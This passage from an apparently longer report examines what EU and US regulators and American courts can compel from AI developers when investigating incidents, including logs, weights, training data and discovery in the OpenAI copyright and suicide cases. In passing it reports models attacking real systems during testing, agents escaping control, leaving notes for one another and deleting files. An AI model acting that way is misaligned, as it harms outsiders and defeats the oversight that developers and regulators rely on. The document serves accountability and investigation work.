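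None of these tests can replace the transcript of the deletion. If a small company ran a fully open model and kept no logs, the investigator might learn a lot about how the model came to delete files in general without finding out why it deleted these particular files. With a closed model, the developer may still have the transcript, but the investigator has to get the developer to hand it over.

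## What regulators can compel

A regulator can sometimes order a developer to hand over a transcript. More often, the law only requires the developer to report that an incident took place. The report gives the developer's version of events, which the developer may later withdraw, as Anthropic did with its first account of the Mythos 5 incident. To check such an account, a regulator needs the power to examine the logs, the training data or the model.

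The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest powers of this kind, but some cover only certain products, and some of the duties that would make those powers useful don't apply yet.

### Examining a model under the AI Act

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation a developer must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate risks that the most capable models pose to the EU as a whole. An alert from the Commission's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation.

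The AI Office can begin an evaluation without waiting for an incident, but it has to connect the evaluation to a legal obligation or to one of those large risks. A small incident may therefore not be enough. A single deleted database, for example, would probably not qualify unless it pointed to a wider pattern.

Article 92 mentions source code and access through APIs, the interfaces that software uses to query a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, also lets the Commission ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

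With that access, an investigator could replay an incident, edit the prompts and record the model's activations. METR could do none of this with OpenAI's sealed internal model. It is less clear that the Commission could demand such a model, because the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release it.

Tracing a failure to training would be harder. The regulation's list doesn't name training data, old checkpoints or reinforcement learning records. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes them, or request them under Article 91, but the developer could dispute either. Neither article expressly lets the Commission order an ablation, so the Commission would probably need the developer's agreement.

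Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the grounds include refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for information and giving misleading answers.

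The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, apparently written shortly before that date, it calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. It doesn't appear to have announced a compelled evaluation or a fine in its first four months with these powers, and nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights.

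### Products built on a model

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, changed who supervises them. Under the amended *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises most products whose developer also made the underlying model, so it would generally handle ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority would normally supervise a recruitment tool that another company builds on GPT.

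| | General-purpose models | A model developer's own products | Other companies' high-risk products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand evidence | The Commission and its AI Office | The AI Office | National market surveillance authorities |
| On what grounds | To assess compliance or investigate a risk to the whole EU | On its own initiative or after a complaint | Where their supervisory tasks require it |
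| What the rules name | Documents, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, employee-level access | Documents, inspections, explanations from staff, access to the system; training data if the product is high-risk | Documents; training, validation and test data; source code as a last resort |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Fines, and daily penalties until the company complies | Fines under national rules |

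High-risk AI systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, or as safety components in regulated goods. For these systems, Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives national authorities full access to the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing, as far as they need it for their work. They can get source code only if they need it to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

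Tracing a failure to training requires both the training data and the model's weights. Of these, the product rules name only the training data, and the model rules name only the weights. The AI Office could in principle combine its powers under both sets of rules when a model's developer also sells a high-risk product. If a national authority is investigating a recruitment tool built on another company's model and can't get information about the model, it has to ask the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

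ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* reproduces a new article with several powers that would help an investigation. The office can question staff and record their answers, copy data and order a company to explain its system. It can also order the company to keep any data needed to assess compliance. If it had issued such an order during the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI could still have withdrawn the flattering version from users, but it would have had to keep the weights and reward data for investigators.

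The office may enter premises only in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. But it can also inspect remotely and impose daily penalties on a company that resists. According to *Article 75c*, these penalties can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company that takes in €20 billion a year, or about €55 million a day, the limit would be roughly €2.7 million for each day of delay.

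### Which logs have to exist

A power to demand logs is useful only if someone kept them. Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including those that help identify risks. The company that provides the system must normally keep any logs it controls for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The deployer has a similar duty under *Article 26*.

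These articles wouldn't have applied to the false tip to the Philadelphia police or to Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in, because neither involved a high-risk product. A general coding agent usually falls outside that category too. If the articles had applied, six months would have been long enough for the false tip, which came to light after 81 days, but might not have been for the break-in, which Anthropic discovered in August.

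Article 12 also leaves open what counts as a relevant event. For some biometric systems, it lists details to log, such as the start and end of each use and the database searched. For other systems, it doesn't expressly require the full context, the model's reasoning or the exact version of the weights, so a company might comply and still lack the records needed to reproduce a failure.

These duties haven't started. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they begin on December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026), for uses such as hiring and policing, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the delay to the fact that the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready.

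The postponement also weakens rules that already formally apply. Article 73, on reporting incidents, and Article 74, on access to data, took effect in August 2026. But the rules that classify a product as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is doubtful whether either article has much practical force before December 2027.

### Reporting an incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days for the most widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition of a serious incident, given in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, also covers serious harm to health, property or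 the environment and breaches of fundamental rights.

The provider then has to investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects evidence that companies might otherwise destroy in good faith. For example, if a company retrains a faulty model to see whether the failure stops and overwrites the only copy of the original, nobody can reproduce the original failure.

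But the provider only has to inform the authorities, not wait for their permission. The rule also refers to alterations made as part of an investigation, and a company might argue that an emergency repair isn't part of one. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt overnight to protect users, and forcing it to wait would have done harm. Requiring companies to save a copy of the system before any repair would protect the evidence without delaying the repair.

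Developers of the most capable models must also report incidents to the AI Office, a duty that Freshfields, a law firm, distinguishes from Article 73. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers may sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. A signatory sends a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and sends a final version within 60 days after that.

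The final report has to include a root-cause analysis. Under the Code, this covers the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, "including the inputs used" and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The list doesn't mention training. It isn't exhaustive, so a flawed reward could count as a contributing factor, but a developer could submit an analysis that looks complete but covers only the prompt and the missing safeguards.

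Anthropic's first account of its incidents was roughly of this kind. It published its revised judgement, with an examination of the training, 41 days later. A final report filed at the 60-day deadline could have included the revision, but one filed as soon as Anthropic had repaired its test environments might have come too early. A regulator who wanted to know about the training would have to request that information.

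Signatories must keep the documentation they gather on an incident for at least five years, but this doesn't clearly oblige them to keep every transcript, checkpoint or training task that might later be relevant. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission is concerned that early signs of an incident are easily lost or overwritten before a company notices the incident, so it wants companies to track such information continuously. The Commission also says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

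### State and federal law in the United States

American states have mostly required developers to report incidents rather than submit their models for examination. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The developer has to give little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it was using the model internally. The law doesn't give the office power to inspect the model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

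The California definition is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of weights that leads to death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls. The Mythos 5 attack would probably not have qualified, because it injured nobody and targeted outsiders rather than Anthropic's controls.

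New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might discover that a company had no working system for keeping transcripts. But an annual audit examines a company's safety practices, not the cause of a particular failure, and the auditor may arrive long after the evidence is gone.

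State attorneys general can get more through their general powers to enforce consumer law. Many can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, without first suing. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general sent such demands to Meta and Character.AI about chatbots the companies allegedly marketed as mental health tools.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can make similar demands. In 2023 it sent one to OpenAI with detailed questions about the data behind its models and how it trained and refined them. Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, the FTC can also order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

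These powers cover consumer products, for which there is the least public evidence. They are suited to obtaining documents and written answers, so an agency could learn which rewards a developer used and read its internal emails about them. A demand for electronic files might in principle extend to the model's weights, but lawyers could do little with a copy without the engineers and hardware to run it.

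No general federal law gives an agency the access to models that the Commission has. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would come closest by requiring developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and weights on request. The White House has instead relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The auditors' access will presumably depend on their contracts, and they can't compel the companies to produce anything.

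METR had no powers at OpenAI comparable to those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) after an air crash. The NTSB can enter the crash site, take custody of the wreckage and flight recorders, test parts and demand records without suspecting anyone of an offence. Regulators also require airlines to fit recorders before anything goes wrong. The manufacturer usually takes part and supplies expertise, but the NTSB leads the investigation and draws the conclusions.

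A developer can copy a model's weights exactly in a few hours, so they are easier to preserve than physical wreckage. But an investigator who has the weights still needs the training records, and no American law requires an AI developer to keep those in a form that would allow an ablation.

The UK has no comparable AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. The institute had good records of its own Mythos 5 incident because it was running the test, but it couldn't have demanded Anthropic's training data.

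### An incident like Mythos 5's

Suppose a model attacks real systems during a developer's private test, as Mythos 5 did, and a product with the same weights is on sale in the EU.

| Authority | What it could demand | What would probably stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Reports, transcripts and other information relevant to compliance; the model, its weights and hosting infrastructure | An ablation; logs held by the testing firm or the victims |
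| National authority in the EU | Very little, unless a high-risk product was involved | The model, except through the AI Office |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A short report, if the incident met the definition | Everything else |
| State attorney general | Documents and answers, if the developer may have broken state law | Experiments on the model |
| FTC | Documents and answers about the developer's practices | Experiments on the model |
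| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing without an agreement | Whatever the developer declines to share |

The AI Office has by far the strongest position, but it would first have to connect the test to the developer's duties or to an EU-wide risk. An attack on outside systems by one of the world's most capable models could reasonably count as such a risk. The office could then obtain the transcript, replay the upload decision with different prompts, and look for signs that the model represented its targets as real. It could also ask how the faulty website and application tasks had scored attempts that used the simulation excuse.

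The office would address its demands to the developer. But in the PyPI incident, some of the best independent evidence would be on the computers of Irregular and the security firms that ran the package. The office might have to rely on their cooperation, as OpenAI relied on Hugging Face's.

The office would also need people who could use the material. METR spent about $400,000 on computing to read 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. Reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged would cost far less per transcript, because METR's were unusually long and it went through them repeatedly. But even at 1% of METR's rate, or about $3 each, the review would cost about $28 million.

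The Commission can pass part of the burden to developers. Under the July regulation, it can specify how fast a model must respond and how much text it must process, so a developer couldn't provide an interface too slow for thousands of reruns. When the AI Office investigates a product and finds a violation, it can recover its costs, including the cost of technical resources. Neither rule clearly provides the computing power for repeated training runs.

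Expertise may be harder to obtain. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR, the organisation with the most experience of these investigations, has worked under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which could count against it. The rule doesn't automatically exclude such experts, and the Commission would be wise to use some discretion because so few people work in the field.

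The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) found that the capacity to respond to incidents "exists on paper only" and that the enforcement architecture is largely absent. The AI Office has gained substantial powers since the 2025 discussions behind that report, but it has not yet shown publicly that it can carry out an investigation like Anthropic's own.

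### Secrets and stolen weights

Developers' concerns about secrecy become more serious when a regulator can demand a model's weights. Every additional copy is another target for thieves, and anyone who obtains a leaked model might run it without its safeguards.

Under the EU's rules, officials and experts have duties of confidentiality, and the Commission must assess an expert's security before appointing them. A developer can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent. Since the Commission can ask for access to the hosting infrastructure, its experts could work on the developer's machines without taking away a copy of the weights.

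The Commission may require a company to switch off logging of how the Commission's experts use its model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the company could see which prompts the experts tried and prepare its answers, or train the behaviour away. But companies also use such logs to detect theft, so switching them off creates a risk for the company. It would protect both sides better if a third party kept the log sealed unless there was a suspected breach.

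Confidentiality also limits what the public learns. If the Commission opens formal proceedings and finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it can disclose material that a company calls secret after giving the company at least a week to object. Otherwise, it has to protect business secrets. For the AI Office's cases about products, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75d AI Act Safeguards and further specification* sets out similar protections and lets the accused company see the office's file under negotiated terms.

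A regulator could therefore read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report and publish only its conclusion. Readers still couldn't check the reasoning, but they would have the judgement of a regulator that didn't need the developer's permission to see the evidence.

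## What courts can compel through litigation

In the United States, people who believe a model has harmed them can sue its developer without waiting for a regulator, and can demand evidence from it before trial in a process called discovery. A developer that would refuse an outside investigator may have to give the opposing lawyers training data, internal messages and a witness to question under oath. But the lawyers get only what bears on their legal claims, and they usually have to keep much of it secret.

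### How discovery works

A plaintiff usually first has to survive a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. In federal court, the complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. In AI cases the developer holds the facts about training, so plaintiffs mostly build their complaints on the conversations they already have. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths.

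Each side can then request documents and electronic data. Requests must be relevant to a claim or defence, and proportionate. To decide what is proportionate, judges weigh the likely value of the evidence against the cost of producing it. They also consider which side has access to the information, which favours anyone suing a closed developer. A protective order limits who may see confidential material, often to outside lawyers and experts.

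Lawyers can also take depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath. A company has to choose someone to speak for it on topics the other side lists, and prepare that person to answer questions about them. Both sides may hire experts to examine the technical evidence and explain it to the judge and jury.

Companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if they would normally delete it. Under federal Rule 37(e), a judge can act if a company loses irreplaceable electronic data because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the data. A developer that carelessly overwrites a checkpoint may therefore avoid those penalties. State courts have their own,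 broadly similar rules.

### The ChatGPT logs

Copyright cases provide the best public record of how judges handle AI evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their models. Other publishers later joined the litigation. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to measure how often it reproduced their work.

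OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, partly because users had asked it to. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated May 13, required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion. Later orders ended this ongoing duty as of September 26, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025).

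The May order applied only to outputs, and only from that day on. It couldn't bring back logs that OpenAI had already deleted, and it didn't mention reward data or old checkpoints. Someone who wants to trace a failure to training should therefore ask for both by name as early as possible.

The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million logs and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected that proposal in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), Wang reasoned that logs without any of the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair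 use defence. Wang also thought that three safeguards protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. An investigator tracing a failure would also want pre-filter logs, because they are closer to what the weights produce by themselves than later logs, which show only what got past the filter.

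A random sample also provides a rate, which a hand-picked set of transcripts can't. PPC Land reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million logs, or 1.2 per million. At that rate, 20 billion conversations would contain about 24,000. But a sample of this size can easily miss a rare failure. If a chatbot does something dangerous once in 100 million conversations, the chance of finding even one case among 20 million is

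1 − *e*^(−0.2) ≈ 18%.

Deletions can also distort the sample. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had continued deleting selected logs and had replaced over a million of them as a result (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. People probably delete intimate conversations more often than requests for recipes, so the sample could lose many of the conversations most useful for studying harmful advice.

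OpenAI's first version of the sample had over 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version in January. Some redaction is tolerable for counting copied sentences, but it is a bigger problem for replaying a conversation, because each redaction is an uncontrolled change to the prompt that may change the model's reply.

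### Training data in a locked room

In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data. It proposed what the parties called a sandbox, a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops OpenAI provided. The court agreed. The News Plaintiffs say that their search was disrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week, and that OpenAI's engineers later erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the machines.

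Similar arrangements are common. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes one in a California case against OpenAI, and a *Joint Stipulation* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic provides for a secure room and a computer with no outside internet access. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a court went further in January 2025 and ordered production of a GPT-4 training dataset under a security protocol.

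The publishers' experts worked under tighter physical restrictions than METR did at OpenAI, but they could complain to a judge. This process took time, and the publishers count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings before they requested sanctions.

Much of that request rests on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, whom OpenAI chose to speak for it. The court found that he had been poorly prepared for his first deposition and ordered a second, which took place in April 2026. The publishers say the second deposition revealed that OpenAI had always been able to search its training data and logs for their work, and had already done so. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, to find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying, and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs.

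OpenAI denies obstructing the case. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the public version redacts the most important parts of Monaco's testimony.

Courts can also investigate why evidence is missing. *OpenAI Attys Must Share Internal Comms In Copyright MDL* (Konnath, 2025) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to disclose their messages about deleted training datasets, rejecting the argument that legal privilege protected them. An injury plaintiff might request similar messages about a deleted checkpoint, although the ruling doesn't guarantee the same result.

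### Copying and learned tendencies

To prove that OpenAI copied an article, a publisher can look for it in the training data. Finding it there is good evidence of copying, whatever effect the article had on the model. (Whether the copying was lawful is a separate argument, and as of November 2 the publishers were still awaiting a ruling on it, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.)

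To prove that training gave a chatbot a tendency to encourage self-harm, a plaintiff has to show how it would have behaved with different training. Searching the training data for text that encourages self-harm wouldn't settle this. Most large web collections probably contain some, and even if the search found none, the tendency could have come from a reward, as with OpenAI's goblins.

Relevance rules have also directed copyright discovery away from the evidence that matters most for tracing a learned tendency. In a suit by authors over Meta's Llama models, the court reasoned that fine-tuning data were relevant if they contained the authors' books, and apparently not otherwise. A plaintiff suing over an injury would want the fine-tuning data whether or not they contained copied works, along with the reward scores.

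It also matters which models a case covers. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) paused one publisher's claims about models that weren't already part of the litigation, including o1. Even a thorough search of GPT-4's training data wouldn't explain a failure in a later model with different post-training.

### Weights, retraining and expert evidence

No American court appears to have ordered a developer to let an opponent inspect a model's weights, run interpretability tools on them or have the model retrained.

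| Evidence | What American courts have ordered so far |
|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Preservation, then production of 20 million and a further 88 million |
| Training data | Inspection in a secure room, and production of at least one dataset |
| Testimony about company systems | A second deposition after an inadequate first one |
| Messages about deleted data | Disclosure, including messages between lawyers |
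| Weights | No known order |
| Interpretability analysis or retraining | No known order |

A plaintiff could reasonably argue for access to the weights, because Federal Rule 34 lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample an opponent's electronic data, and weights are electronic data. The developer would object that a leak could be disastrous, and the judge might again limit inspection to a secure room, this time with enough computing power to run the model.

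Retraining is harder to compel, because discovery generally doesn't oblige a party to create new evidence. But the plaintiff can ask for the results of any ablation the developer has already run. In a suit over the PyPI incident, for example, Anthropic's comparisons of different versions of Mythos 5 would be an obvious request.

Under federal Rule 702, the party offering an expert must also persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Judges often ask whether the method is testable, whether it has a known error rate and whether other specialists accept it. California's state courts put particular weight on general acceptance when a scientific technique is new.

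Rerunning an incident with changed prompts should do fairly well under these rules because the opposing expert can repeat the experiment and ordinary statistics describe the uncertainty. The main dispute would probably be whether the expert used the right model version and the full context. An expert who relied on retraining would need to train several models per branch to rule out the random seed as the cause of any difference.

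Natural language autoencoders would face more serious objections, because their output often includes made-up details and Anthropic's readings of the Mythos 5 transcript had no control. A judge might let an expert use such readings to support other evidence, but they would be a poor basis for telling a jury that a model knew it was attacking a real company.

Selective testing is another risk. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a group of authors attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint, and OpenAI asked for all their prompts and outputs, including those that didn't help their case. The court protected the unused tests as lawyers' preparation for the case, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). Midpage's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that music publishers suing Anthropic claimed the same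 protection. They had handed over nearly 5,000 pairs of prompts and replies but withheld others they hadn't relied on.

If a model misbehaves in 1% of replies, a lawyer who tries 500 prompts will get about five bad replies and can put only those in the complaint. Federal rules require most hired experts to disclose the data they considered, so an expert who ran the tests and testifies should have to disclose the other 495 replies too. Those replies might not have to be disclosed if the lawyers ran the tests themselves and gave the expert only the five bad ones.

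### The injury cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims about the app's design to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and several similar ones before any jury heard the evidence.

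A settlement may be best for a grieving family, but it can leave everyone else with little information. The public can often see documents that lawyers file with a court, but generally has no right to the much larger volume that the two sides only exchange with each other. Protective orders commonly require lawyers to return or destroy confidential material once a case ends. So even if one family's expert identified the training reward that produced a harmful behavior, the next family's expert might have to repeat the work.

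Matthew and Maria Raine have sued OpenAI in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025. Their *Complaint* (2025) alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and other wrongs. The design claim doesn't require them to show whether the fault lay in the weights, the system prompt or a missing safeguard, because OpenAI controlled all of these. That makes the case easier to prove, but it also means a jury could find for the parents without deciding what part training played.

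Some of the allegations concern how OpenAI shaped the model. According to Fortune (2025), the suit claims that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Raine's conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement first. Internal test results and launch reviews would help settle whether that is true.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI requested memorial attendee list in ChatGPT suicide lawsuit* reports that the amended lawsuit alleges OpenAI weakened its rules in February 2025. OpenAI allegedly removed suicide prevention from a list of disallowed content and instructed the model only to take care in risky situations. The family says Raine's use then rose from dozens of chats a day to 300 a day in April, and the share with self-harm content rose from 1.6% in January to 17%. The timing fits their claim, but his state of mind may also have been getting worse. Replaying the same conversations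 on the model versions from before and after the change would be a better test, and the family would need OpenAI to supply both.

OpenAI's defence concerns the causal link between ChatGPT's replies and Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Raine had shown risk factors for years and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The forensic methods can help explain why ChatGPT replied as it did, but they can't determine whether the replies contributed to his death. If a jury decided that the replies didn't contribute, it wouldn't need to consider the training.

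Defendants can also use discovery to request private information from plaintiffs. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. The family called this intentional harassment. There appears to be no public record of what OpenAI has produced in return about the model's training.

### California's case against OpenAI

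A state has more reason than a family to insist on public answers. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Florida had sued the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

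On this theory, the state has to prove what OpenAI knew and how it responded, but not which part of the training produced the behaviour. Records from training could still be important, because internal messages from May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another, could show whether anyone recognised the danger. Discovery might therefore reach the history that OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded.

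The state had already served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, state investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the company had made public.

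California wants court orders that change OpenAI's practices, the return of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If the court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation, 53 incidents would cost OpenAI $265,000. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each customer that OpenAI misled. The orders to change its practices would probably still matter more than the penalties.

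OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The case is less than three weeks old and no judge appears to have ruled on any part of it, so the complaint's claims remain allegations.

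### The European alternative

A claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) depends less on the claimant finding the technical cause. The directive applies to products, including software, put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, and a model's developer may be liable when another company's product contains the model. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally.

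Under Article 9, if a claimant asks the court to order disclosure and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Courts must consider trade secrets and can take steps to protect them. They can also require a company to present its evidence in a form that is easy to access and understand, so a developer might have to explain its reward data instead of handing over an unlabelled archive.

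The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 provides several presumptions:

- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after such an order, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
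- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these.

Suppose a health chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a drug, and the user is seriously injured. A court orders the company to disclose the transcript, the model version and its safety tests. The company refuses, so the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. Because an overdose is a typical result of wrong dosage advice, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. The company pays unless it rebuts one of these presumptions. The court doesn't need to know whether the chatbot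 learned the wrong dose in training or a faulty tool misplaced a decimal point, and it has no good way to find out without the company's evidence.

The penalty for withholding evidence applies only to evidence covered by Article 9, which is evidence at the defendant's disposal. A company that never kept a transcript may therefore be better placed than one that kept it and refused to disclose it. The presumption for technically complex cases could still help the claimant, but only if other evidence shows that a defect or a causal link was likely.

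The presumptions give developers a reason to investigate, because a company that can trace the overdose advice to a pharmacy's faulty database is much more likely to rebut the claim against its model. But a developer might prefer to lose a modest claim if defending against it would require disclosing its reward design.
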